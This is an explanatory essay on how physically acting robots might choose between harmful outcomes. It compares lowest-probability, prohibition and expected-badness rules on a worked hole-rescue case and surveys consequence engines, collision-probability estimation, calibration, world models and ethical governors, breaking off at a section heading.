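# How physically acting robots decide about harm: probability, prohibition and the badness of outcomes

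## The question and a worked case

Robots that work near people can hurt them. A delivery robot on a pavement, a lifting machine in a hospital ward and a mobile arm in a warehouse all have mass and speed, and their control software must constantly choose between movements, some of which may knock a person down. Machine ethics, the study of how machines might take moral considerations into account, offers several ways to choose. Engineers can have the robot pick the action least likely to hurt anyone. They can give it a list of acts it may never perform. Or they can assign a number to how bad each possible outcome would be, and have the robot weight those numbers by how likely the outcomes are.

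Suppose a robot picks the action least likely to hurt anyone. Has it made an ethical decision, or only done a calculation? The answer depends partly on what kind of thing a robot is, but a good deal of it depends on simpler matters, such as which facts the calculation included and which it left out. A case small enough to check by hand can make these matters clear.

### A person, a hole and a robot

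The case comes from Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot and a human near a hole deep enough to be a serious hazard to both. The robot senses the hole and the human, and it has four possible next actions. If it drives straight ahead, it falls in. If it turns left or stands still, it stays safe, but the human keeps walking and falls. If it turns right, it may collide with her at low speed before she reaches the edge. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) points out that a robot that can predict the human's future as well as its own could sometimes choose to collide with her to keep her out of the hole.

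Other researchers took up the scenario. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, lists "falling prevention" as a separate use case, with three related papers on it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) had already described the collision as "against the rules" but also the more ethical option, because it avoids the greater harm of the fall.

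Winfield and colleagues compare the actions by giving each outcome a number for its estimated degree of danger: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for fatal. In their table, every action leads to exactly one outcome for the human, 4 if the robot turns right and 10 otherwise. They don't list probability separately, but the 4 and the 10 reflect both how bad the outcome is and, to some extent, how likely it is. They give the 10 to "likely to fall into a hole" and describe the 4 as "unsafe but probably low-risk".

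The version used from here on separates the two. A person is walking toward a hole she has not seen, and the robot can stand still or step into her path. This version leaves out the other two actions because they help her no more than standing still does. It also leaves out damage to the robot, which the original scores alongside harm to her. The person can stay unhurt (scored 0), be bumped by the robot at low speed (4), or fall (10).

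The probabilities are invented for illustration. If the robot stands still, she falls with probability 0.5 and is otherwise unhurt, perhaps because she looks down in time. If the robot steps in, it bumps her with probability 0.9, she still falls with probability 0.05, and she is unhurt with probability 0.05. The three outcomes are mutually exclusive, so a bump that ends with her in the hole counts only as a fall.

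| The robot's action | Unhurt (badness 0) | Bumped (badness 4) | Falls (badness 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Step into her path | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

### Harm, severity and risk

Harm here means a setback to someone's wellbeing. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg say many philosophers share something close to this as an "attractive first thought", that harming a person somehow involves affecting her wellbeing for the worse. Philosophers disagree about the details. On one leading account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not occurred. On its main rival, an event harms her if it causes her to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg think counterexamples refute both accounts, and they defend the first thought more or less as it stands.

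Some of the trouble comes from confusing two questions, as Unruh (2022) points out in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, we can ask whether Bob suffered a harm and whether Ann harmed him. If the robot stands still and the person falls, she has certainly suffered a harm, but whether the robot harmed her is open to dispute, since it neither dug the hole nor pushed her. The table records only what she suffers.

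It also counts the bump as a harm, even where the bump saves her. Unruh gives the similar example of a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. She may be better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm. A reader who denies that the bump harmed the person, because of what it spared her, is taking a position on what we should compare her condition with.

Severity is a number or rank for how bad an outcome is for a person. The 0, 4 and 10 are severities. Probability is how likely an outcome is if the robot takes a certain action.

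The entry *Risk* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007) distinguishes five technical senses of the word, two of which matter here. In the older sense, the risk of an unwanted event is its probability. In the other, it is that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity. This second sense entered risk analysis through a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now standard in many disciplines. From here on, "risk" has the second sense, and the first is called "probability". The distinction matters in practice because two engineers can both claim to have built a robot that minimises risk, but if they mean different things by the word, their robots may behave differently.

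An action usually has more than one possible outcome. Its expected badness is the sum over all of them:

expected badness = (probability of outcome 1 × severity of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × severity of outcome 2) + …

An action unrelated to the hole might have a 0.2 chance of an outcome of severity 5, a 0.1 chance of one of severity 3, and no harm otherwise. Its expected badness is (0.2 × 5) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.3. This is the average severity one would approach by repeating the action many times under the same conditions, not the severity of any single outcome.

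The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are known. Decision theorists call this a decision "under risk", and use "under uncertainty" for cases where the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. According to the encyclopedia's entry on risk, the clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones such as fair dice and coins, and treating a real decision the same way is a choice to simplify. A robot at the edge of a real hole would have to estimate the probability given here as 0.5, and its estimate could be wrong.

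### Two kinds of ethical theory

According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes the classic utilitarian form, in which the right act is the one that yields the greatest total of good minus bad, with everyone's good counting equally.

Duty-based theories, which philosophers call deontological, judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar forms of these theories forbid some choices no matter how good the effects would be. The stock example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Deontologists rule out the killing, which consequentialism appears to require.

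The sections that follow compare three ways for the robot to choose:

- Lowest probability of any harm. The robot adds up, for each action, the chances of all outcomes in which someone gets hurt, and takes the action with the smallest total. Severity plays no part, so a bruise and a broken neck count alike.
- Obedience to prohibitions. A prohibition excludes an act whatever its expected results. "Do not collide with a person" is an obvious candidate for a robot. What the robot does among the acts that remain is a further matter.
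- Lowest expected badness. The robot works out the sum above for each action and takes the action with the smallest result.

Prohibition corresponds roughly to duty-based ethics, and weighing the badness of outcomes corresponds roughly to consequentialism. The match is loose because most consequentialists offer their theory as a standard of what makes acts right, not as a procedure to follow before acting. The entry on consequentialism makes a comparison with golfers, whose shots obey the laws of physics although golfers don't calculate forces. An engineer who cared only about consequences might therefore install a short list of prohibitions, reasoning that a robot with poor estimates does less damage when it follows simple rules. The probability rule fits neither theory well. It considers consequences but ignores how bad they are, which most consequentialists would want to know first.

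Consequentialists also disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual consequences or by those the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and a freak accident kills him on the way. On the first view she acted wrongly, though nobody should blame her, while on the second she did nothing wrong. A robot cannot know the actual consequences when it chooses, so any method it runs has to use expected ones. A fall after the robot has stepped in, which has a probability of 0.05 in the table, would therefore not by itself show that stepping in was the wrong choice.

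### Where the ethics would be

One simple answer to whether the robot decides or only calculates follows from what the encyclopedia's entry on risk describes as the conventional division of labour. Under this division, moral philosophy evaluates acts in situations where nothing is uncertain, and decision theory combines those evaluations with probabilities to derive what it is rational to do, without further moral input. On this view, all the ethics is in the severity numbers that people supplied beforehand, and the robot only does arithmetic with them.

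The same entry gives a reason to doubt that the division is so clean. Throwing a brick down on a person from a high building differs morally from throwing one down without first making sure that nobody is below. The first act intends an injury and the second imposes a risk of one, and it is not obvious how a probability calculus would express that difference. A defender of the division can describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "struck on purpose" and "struck by accident" become separate outcomes with separate severities. This captures much of the difference, but according to the entry it still misses whatever is wrong with taking the risk itself, because taking a risk is not a property of any of the outcomes that might result.

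The hole case also has features of this sort. If the robot intervenes, it deliberately runs into her without her consent, though she would probably agree if there were time to ask. The table has no column for any of this. Someone who thinks these features matter can say that the calculation leaves out part of the ethical problem without claiming that a robot cannot have ethics at all. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whose comments Winfield quotes in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), credits his robot with attending to "one kind of moral consideration", which leaves room for others.

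### What a body adds

Anyone who makes calculations about other people's injuries faces these problems, whether an insurer or a robot. A machine that acts physically faces additional ones.

The robot cannot abstain, because halting is one of the options in the table and carries a 0.5 chance of a fall. In other situations, stopping is the obvious safe response for a machine near people. In the same Robohub article, Winfield's example of a machine designed to avoid harm is a robot that halts when a human walks in front of it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that Winfield's system counts failing to intercept a person who might otherwise come into danger as a negative consequence of the robot's choice, just as it counts colliding with her. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics likewise bars a robot both from injuring a human and from letting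 one come to harm "through inaction".

Some ethical theories treat causing harm and failing to prevent it differently. The encyclopedia's entry on deontological ethics contrasts holding a baby's head under water with seeing a baby face down in a puddle and doing nothing. On one version of the theory, the first breaks a categorical duty, but the second does so only if one has some special relationship to the child. Otherwise, any duty to rescue the baby is of another kind. So "the robot only stood there" is a partial defence on some views and no defence on others. Under either view, the robot's designers have settled in advance what it does when a person is about to fall, even if they never considered the case.

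The robot also has little time, because the person is a few steps from the edge. If it is still deciding when she gets there, the result is the same as if it had stood still. Winfield and colleagues had their robot update its predictions for the next ten seconds every half second, but it still failed at some rescues when it wavered between two "people" in danger. A fair comparison of methods has to include how long each takes and how much information it needs before it can start.

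Some injuries, such as a broken neck, are also permanent, while a bruise heals. Expected badness averages over many imagined repetitions, but this person walks toward this hole only once. The scale measures the bump and the fall in the same units, so one fall, which Winfield and colleagues' original wording would class as fatal, counts exactly as much as two and a half low-speed bumps.

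## Predicting what each action leads to, and how likely it is

The table for the hole case lists the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. A real robot would have to work out both while the person is walking. Winfield's group predicts the outcomes with a simulator that runs alongside the robot's controller. Engineers who design robots to move through crowds have put more effort into estimating the probabilities.

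### The consequence engine

A consequence engine is a simulator inside the robot that predicts the outcome of each available action before the robot takes one. In the design of Winfield and colleagues, one cycle runs like this:

1. A tracking module finds where the robot, the person and the hazards are, and which way each is moving.
2. The engine copies this scene into the simulator.
3. The simulator runs one candidate action several seconds into the future, moving the person as well as the robot.
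4. An evaluator records the physical result for each of them, for example that the robot stays safe and the person falls.
5. When the engine has tried every candidate, a separate layer applies the safety and ethical rules and passes the weighted actions to the robot's action selection, which picks one.

The simulator contains models of the robot and its surroundings. It also contains an exact copy of the robot's controller, as Winfield and Blackmore (2021) explain in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*. The copy matters because a robot rarely follows a command exactly. If the real robot would swerve around a chair on its way to the person, the simulated one swerves too and arrives equally late.

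The robot can drive without the engine. On Robohub, Winfield compares the engine to a governor, which blocks bad actions and leaves the controller to choose among the rest. That comparison fits a robot avoiding a wall better than one attempting a rescue. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that the ethical version of the engine is meant to divert the robot from its task, and a veto alone can't do that. The engine can only compare the actions it receives, so intercepting the person in danger must already be one of them.

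If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the least unsafe outcome for her. In Winfield's original scenario, this rule makes the robot turn right and accept the collision. Winfield likens this ordering, which puts the person's safety before the robot's, to Asimov's laws.

### Rescues with wheeled robots

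Winfield and colleagues tried the rule on e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square in a 220 by 180 cm arena. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles with infrared sensors, but it could not detect the hole. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions and a laptop ran the simulator, so the experiment mainly tested how the robot chooses, not how well it perceives.

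Computing time limited the number of candidate actions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second cycle, enough for about thirty actions of ten seconds each. The researchers laid a grid of six by five target points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, and each action consisted of driving to one of these points.

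Alone, the robot steered around the hole every time. With one proxy human present, it rescued the proxy in every run. When the simulation showed the proxy, another e-puck robot, falling into the hole, the robot left its route and drove toward it. This triggered the proxy's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole, and the robot then returned to its route. The rescues did not need the deliberate collision in the thought experiment, but they depended on the proxy turning away, which a pedestrian looking at her phone might not do.

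The researchers then added a second proxy human, starting at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield reports that in 33 runs the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had enough time to save at least one. In videos of the failures, the robot sets off toward one proxy, detects the danger to the other almost at once, changes direction and arrives too late for either. Chance seems to explain many of the successes. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other. The team could have added a tie-breaking rule but decided against it because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one.

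The engine's lack of memory is probably part of the cause. It starts from scratch every half second, which Winfield and colleagues count as an advantage. The simulator assumes that the other robot will keep moving in a straight line, and frequent restarts correct the resulting errors as the two robots approach each other. But the engine also keeps no record that a rescue is under way. Having set off toward one proxy affects its next decision only to the extent that the robot is now closer to that proxy.

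Later experiments used busier scenes. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) had a robot travel the length of a narrow corridor while several others moved at random. The engine labelled an action dangerous if it would bring any other robot within 22 cm, and safe otherwise. Robohub's *Simulation based internal models for safer robots* reports a mean "danger ratio" of about 20% for a robot that only reacted to obstacles and zero for the robot with the engine, which took slightly longer and travelled slightly further. With only two labels, passing at 21 cm counts the same as a head-on crash.

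Prediction gets harder when the other party is predicting too. Winfield and Blackmore describe two robots, each with its own consequence engine, approaching each other from opposite ends of an arena. They usually passed without trouble, but one time in five both turned the same way and had to sidestep each other, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past. Similarly, if the person at the hole sees the robot coming and steps aside, the prediction it acted on is out of date.

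### The humanoid version

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) rebuilt the engine for small humanoid NAO robots. A blue NAO ran the engine and a red one stood in for the human. The arena held two small tables, A and B, and in each experiment the researchers designated one of them as dangerous.

About once a second, the blue robot guessed which table the red one was heading for by comparing its gaze direction with the direction of each table. It then considered going to either table or to one of three points along the red robot's expected path, leaving out any destination it could not reach in time. For each remaining destination, it simulated both robots walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within half a metre of each other. It scored where both would end up, mainly by their distance from the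 danger, and put the red robot's safety ahead of everything else.

| Experiment | Dangerous table | Red robot | Order to blue robot | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Stands still | None | Abandoned its preset destination B and went to A |
| 2 | B | Stands still | Go to B | Went to B |
| 3 | A | Walks to A | None | Blocked the red robot's path, then went on to B |
| 4 | A | Walks to A | Go to B | Blocked the red robot's path, then obeyed |

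In the third experiment, the blue robot had to go closer to the danger than the red one did, because it could only stop the red robot by getting in front of it. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier preprint of the study, includes a check on the fourth experiment. When the researchers made table A safe, the blue robot left the red one alone and carried out its order at once. So the blue robot intercepted the red one only when it was walking into danger.

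The same program produced all of these behaviours, and the researchers changed only the destinations, the orders and the location of the danger. This is good evidence that the mechanism does what its designers intended, but little evidence of how it would work with real people. The robots' top speeds were only 3 and 8 cm per second, and the paper plots only about five trials of an experiment. More importantly, the blue robot's model of the "human" was close to perfect because the experimenters had programmed the human as well. The red robot that played the human looked where it was going, walked straight there and stopped half a metre from an obstacle, as the model assumed.

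The humanoid version also overrode its current destination only if the best alternative scored at least 0.2 better than the next best, so that small fluctuations in the scores would not send it back and forth. This margin might have helped the e-puck that wavered between two proxies. However, Vanderelst and Winfield used only one proxy human, and a margin doesn't determine which of two equally endangered people to save.

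Even a good simulator of moving bodies cannot predict some consequences. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* gives risks to free will and autonomy as an example. In the hole case, the simulator could predict that stepping in front of the person would stop her, but not whether she would object.

### From one future to a probability

These engines simulate each action once and get one future for it. The worked case shows why one future isn't enough. If the robot stands still, the person is as likely to fall as to stay unhurt, each with probability 0.5, so there is no single most likely outcome to record. If the engine recorded the worst possible outcome instead, it would record a fall for both actions, because she sometimes falls even when the robot steps in. Under Winfield's rule, she would then count as equally safe either way, and the robot could choose whichever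 action is safest for itself.

To do better, the robot needs probabilities. The uncertainty starts with its sensors, which give only approximate positions for the person and the robot. Engineers usually represent each position as a bell curve centered on the best guess, with a spread that shows how uncertain the guess is. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) accounts for both spreads, because a robot that has misjudged its own position can hit someone whose position it knows exactly.

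The robot then has to predict where she will be over the next few seconds. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) uses a simple method: it extends her current path in a straight line and widens the spread of possible positions with time. Serfling and colleagues move the best guess along a series of likely waypoints at her current speed. Geisslinger's *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses a neural network to predict a road user's path, and the uncertainty in that prediction, from a map and their recent path.

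The collision probability at a given moment is the share of her possible positions that overlaps the space the robot will occupy. Suppose that in two seconds she will be somewhere along a four-metre stretch of path, with every point equally likely. If the robot will block one metre of that stretch, the collision probability is 1/4. When a two-dimensional bell curve describes her possible positions, the calculation becomes an integral. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) integrates over a circle around the robot's planned position, and Geisslinger integrates over the outline of the car. The same calculation, with the hole in place of the robot, gives the chance that she walks into the hole.

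Geisslinger points out that this is an approximation, because it counts a collision only if the two shapes overlap at the moment in question. If the prediction puts her on the far side of the robot, and she could only have got there by passing through it, the integral misses the collision.

With several people nearby, planners often want the chance of hitting at least one of them. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities for each person, then

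chance of at least one collision = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If two people each have a 0.1 probability of ending up in the robot's path, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. This formula assumes that they move independently. Two friends walking arm in arm would break this assumption, since if one ends up in the robot's path, the other probably does too.

The robot must also combine the collision probabilities from each moment along its route. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* adds them up over the predicted time steps, up to a fixed horizon, and gives each a weight that reflects the chance of avoiding the collision before it happens.

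When the shapes or movements are too complicated for a formula, the robot can estimate probabilities by sampling. It runs the simulator many times for the same action, drawing a slightly different speed, heading and starting position for her each time, and counts how often each outcome occurs. If she falls in 500 of 1,000 runs, the estimated probability of a fall is 0.5.

A robot at the edge of a hole may not have time to run many simulations. The 2014 engine ran about thirty per half second, or fifteen for each of the two actions in the worked case. With fifteen runs, an estimate of a true probability of 0.5 would typically be off by about 0.13. Rare outcomes may not appear at all. If the robot steps in, she falls with probability 0.05, so the chance that no fall appears in fifteen runs is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%, and in that case the robot would conclude that stepping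 in never leads to a fall.

### Calibration

Even with unlimited computing time, the robot's probability estimates could be wrong. They are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that when the robot estimates a 10% chance of collision, a collision follows about 10% of the time. A single case can't show whether the estimates are calibrated, because a 10% estimate may have been correct even if the robot then hits someone.

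The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened (1 for a collision, 0 for none), so lower is better. Suppose one collision occurs in ten similar encounters. Forecasting 0.1 each time gives a Brier score of 0.09, and forecasting 0.5 each time gives 0.25. Forecasting 0 each time gives 0.1, which is hardly worse than the correct forecast. Another standard score, the log loss, penalizes that mistake much more severely, because it becomes infinite when an event forecast as impossible occurs.

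Serfling and colleagues argue that researchers have rarely applied such scores to robots while they are moving among people. Evaluations usually count collisions or completed journeys and accept the robot's own uncertainty estimates without checking them. According to their review, several studies of planners that limit collision probability found far fewer collisions than the limit allowed, which means the robots were more cautious than their designers had asked for. A robot that overestimates every risk may stop in the middle of a crowd and stay there. If it underestimates a risk, it may take a path that passes its own safety check and hit someone.

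Very large uncertainty can also lead a robot to accept a dangerous path, an effect Serfling and colleagues call probability dilution. Suppose a robot's sensor places a person somewhere within an area of two square metres, and the robot's path covers one square metre of it. If all positions are equally likely, the collision probability is 0.5. With a much worse sensor, which places her only within an area of twenty square metres, the probability falls to 0.05, although she is in no less danger. A robot that rejects any path with a collision probability above 0.1 would therefore reject this path with the better sensor but take it with the worse one.

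Testing calibration for serious injuries is harder still, because no one will let people walk into real holes to collect enough data on falls. Serfling and colleagues ran their tests in simulation, with a robot driving 36 metres down a featureless corridor among simulated pedestrians. They could then compare predicted collisions with actual ones, but this approach assumes that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

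A perfectly calibrated predictor can also be useless for choosing between actions if it doesn't show how the outcome depends on what the robot does. Suppose a robot in the worked case stood still half the time and stepped in the other half. The person would fall in 27.5% of all cases. A predictor that gave 27.5% whatever the robot did would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the robot choose, because both actions would appear equally risky.

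### Learned world models

Many recent systems learn from data how outcomes depend on actions. A world model is a neural network, trained on recordings of a robot at work, that predicts what will happen next if the robot takes a certain action. The predictions are often video frames or a compressed version of them. A world model does the same job as the simulator in Winfield's engine, but nobody has to program the surroundings by hand. Vanderelst and Winfield had already considered letting a robot predict from stored or learned pairs of actions and outcomes. They expected this to need less computing than a simulation, but thought a simulation could give correct predictions even in situations the robot had never met.

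Several systems from 2026 use world models as a safety check before the robot moves. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a model to predict low-resolution images of what each candidate action would lead to. A component trained on labelled hazards estimates the risk in each predicted future, and the robot takes only actions whose risk is below a threshold. If no action passes, the robot retreats. This is sensible for an arm that might knock over a bottle, but at the hole it would amount to standing still. They report that the check stopped a real robot arm from toppling objects. *ContactGuard* (2026) makes a similar check just before a robot touches something, predicting from the planned movement whether the contact will go wrong.

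*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) trains a model only on successful runs of two-armed robots handling cables in data centres. During operation, signs such as high model uncertainty suggest that something is going wrong. The researchers set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses normal runs kept out of training to hold false alarms near a chosen rate. This approach doesn't require examples of every possible accident, but an alarm indicates only that events look unusual, not how bad they are.

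*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that released world models often predicted success for actions that fail. The researchers took recordings of successful actions, altered the movements, for example by loosening the grip or opening the hand too early, and carried out the altered movements to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model gave a success value above 0.5 to 79% of the actions that failed.

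The AUROC is more informative. Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The released model scored 0.497 on those tasks, which means it was no better than guessing at telling successes from failures.

Further training on the altered actions, both those that failed and those that still succeeded, reduced the share of failures with a high success value to 30% and raised the AUROC to 0.743. False alarms also rose, to 38% of successful actions, compared with 31% for a model trained without the altered actions. In tests on a real robot arm moving a cup, the retrained models reached an AUROC of 0.95 or more, compared with 0.65 and 0.70 for models trained further on successes alone. Each of these tests included only 15 failing actions.

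The gains did not carry over to every set of tasks. On one set, the retrained model predicted failure for nearly every action, including 99% of those that succeeded, so a robot relying on it would refuse to do almost anything. The model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of the actions that failed, but its AUROC was 0.493, about the same as chance.

Xu and colleagues compared training on failures made by altering a successful action with training on the same number of failures from a robot's ordinary attempts. The altered actions produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successes and failures, while the ordinary failures produced a gap of only 0.014. This is probably because a model that has seen only one action in each situation can learn what usually happens there without learning what difference the action makes. A robot needs to know that difference when deciding, for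 example, whether to step in front of someone.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a robot searching for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. If the robot compares thirty actions and the model has made a large favourable error about one of them, the robot is likely to choose that one. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a method intended to limit the effects of such errors. It measures the model's recent errors while the robot works and adjusts the boundary of what counts as unsafe. In a simulated test with a robot arm under ordinary model errors, this method had the fewest failures of those compared and completed tasks at a similar rate.

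Xu and colleagues measured failed tasks, such as a cup the arm misplaced, not injuries to people. Their figures show how well learned models can tell good actions from bad ones when a researcher can repeat both as often as she likes. Nobody can repeatedly let pedestrians fall to collect data, so a model's predictions at the hole could well be less accurate.

### The worst few per cent

To compare actions, a robot has to summarize the possible outcomes of each one. Expected badness is the average severity of all the outcomes, weighted by their probability. Tail measures use only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5% or 10%. The best-known tail measure, conditional value at risk, is the average severity within that share.

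Suppose one action always causes a harm of severity 1, while another causes a harm of severity 10 one time in ten and no harm otherwise. Both have an expected badness of 1, but the average severity in the worst 10% of cases is 1 for the first action and 10 for the second. A designer who cares most about avoiding disasters would want the robot to treat these actions differently, which a tail measure such as this average allows.

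In the worked case, the worst 10% of outcomes after standing still are all falls, so the tail measure is 10. After stepping in, half of the worst 10% are falls and half are bumps, so the measure is (0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 4) / 0.1 = 7. On this measure the robot should step in. If the designer uses the worst 5% instead, the outcomes counted are all falls for both actions, so both score 10. The measure then can't distinguish between the actions, even though a fall is ten times as likely if the robot stands still.

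The extreme version is to judge each action only by its worst possible outcome, regardless of probability, as under the maximin principle in Geisslinger's framework for self-driving cars. This doesn't distinguish between the two actions either, because a fall is possible after both.

Tail measures also need more samples than averages do. The worst 5% of fifteen simulated runs is less than one run, so a robot with the computing power of the 2014 engine would have almost no data on the worst outcomes.

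### What the lowest-probability rule chooses

The lowest-probability rule compares the total chance that the person gets hurt under each action.

- Stand still: 0 (bump) + 0.5 (fall) = 0.5
- Step into her path: 0.9 (bump) + 0.05 (fall) = 0.95

The rule chooses to stand still, and the robot lets her walk on toward the hole.

If a hundred people approach a hundred such holes and the robots stand still, about fifty people fall and fifty are unhurt. If the robots step in, about ninety get a low-speed bump, five fall and five are unhurt. Under the rule, the robots stand still, because fifty people are hurt that way rather than ninety-five. This avoids ninety bumps but leads to 45 more falls.

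The robot stands still because the rule treats a bump and a fall as the same event. It would do so whether the hole were a shallow ditch or a mineshaft, even if the bump were only a brush against her sleeve. More accurate predictions would not help, since the probabilities in the worked case are assumed to be exact. With the figures for stepping in unchanged, the robot would intervene only if the chance of a fall after standing still were above 0.95.

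The rule is defensible when all the likely harms are about equally bad. A slow, light robot in a crowded museum can do little worse than bump into people, so it is reasonable to choose the action with the lowest chance of a bump. The designers also don't have to estimate injuries, which are harder to predict than contact. The rule works badly when the possible harms differ greatly, particularly when preventing a large harm means causing a small one.

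A defender could reply that the robot should minimise the probability of a fall and ignore bumps. That works here, because the chance of a fall is 0.05 if the robot steps in and 0.5 if it does not. But the result depends on which event the designers choose to count. The crowd planners described above count collisions between the robot and a person, and by that measure standing still is nearly perfect, because a person who walks into the hole has not collided with the robot. Designers who count only falls have in effect made a severity scale with two values, 0 for a bump and 1 for a fall. On that scale, the robot would knock over any number of people to prevent one fall into the hole, as long as none of them fell in.

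## Forbidding acts

A robot that follows prohibitions doesn't have to compare probabilities. Its designers list acts it must never perform, and an action filter checks each proposed action before the command reaches the motors. Some filters store the rules as logical statements and remove any action that breaks one. Others store them as geometry, such as a zone around each person that the robot must not enter, and can correct a movement that breaks a rule instead of cancelling it.

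### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the best-known logical filter, the ethical governor, for armed robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* reports that researchers generally regard it as the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons. When the software proposes to fire, the governor goes through these steps:

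1. It turns sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target has been identified" and "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks these statements against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and from the mission's own rules. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. If none applies, it looks for an obligation that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
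4. If there is an obligation, it searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage to bystanders and buildings. It still blocks the attack if that damage is too great for a target of this military importance.

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. In one test, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where its mission allowed attacks. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and the aircraft flew on. In another test, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The prohibitions that protected the hospital absolutely did not cover those people, so only the damage calculation in the last step protected them.

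The group assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately, and the test scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. The design also relies on an armed robot always being able to hold fire without breaking any of the prohibitions, so the governor always has a permitted action.

### Correcting a movement

A delivery robot chooses a new speed and direction many times a second, and cancelling every imperfect choice would leave it stuck. Many engineers therefore use a control barrier function, a number that measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule. Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from any person. Its margin, written h, is its distance from the nearest person minus half a metre. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

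rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. In words, the robot may use up its margin, but only at a rate proportional to how much is left. If α is 1 per second, a robot 2.5 metres from someone has a margin of 2 metres and may close the distance at up to 2 metres per second. At a distance of 1 metre, it may close at only half a metre per second, and at half a metre it may not come any closer. A larger α lets it approach faster and brake later.

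If the proposed movement satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the movement with the closest permitted one. A robot driving straight at someone slows down, while one approaching at an angle keeps its sideways motion and loses some of its motion toward the person. A related device, called a shield, usually works with a fixed set of actions and removes those that could lead to a forbidden state.

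If the robot starts outside the zone and satisfies the inequality at every moment, it never enters the zone. This guarantee is mathematical, but it holds only if the robot has located people correctly and some permitted movement exists. If a person walks toward the robot at 1.5 metres per second and the robot can back away at only 1 metre per second, no movement satisfies the inequality once the person is less than a metre away.

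### "Never touch a person"

In the worked case, the obvious rule is "never touch a person". If the robot steps into the person's path, they bump with probability 0.9, so the filter removes that action. The robot can then only stand still, and the person falls with probability 0.5.

The lowest-probability rule also made the robot stand still, but under that rule the robot would step in if a fall became almost certain. Under the prohibition, it would stay still even then, because the prohibition covers only what the robot does to people, and the robot doesn't cause a fall into the hole.

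Isaac Asimov tried to close this gap with a clause in his First Law that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second.

With the inaction clause added, standing still is no longer clearly permitted, because the robot may be letting her fall. Stepping in isn't clearly permitted either, because the robot will probably hurt her. The ranking of the laws doesn't help, because both options threaten to break the First Law. The designers could decide that a low-speed bump is too minor to count as an injury, which would favour stepping in. But they would then be judging severity, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. It is also unclear what an absolute rule requires when a harm is only likely.

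A robot still has to do something when its filter has rejected every available action. Many machines stop, which at the hole means standing still.

### What a list of forbidden acts leaves out

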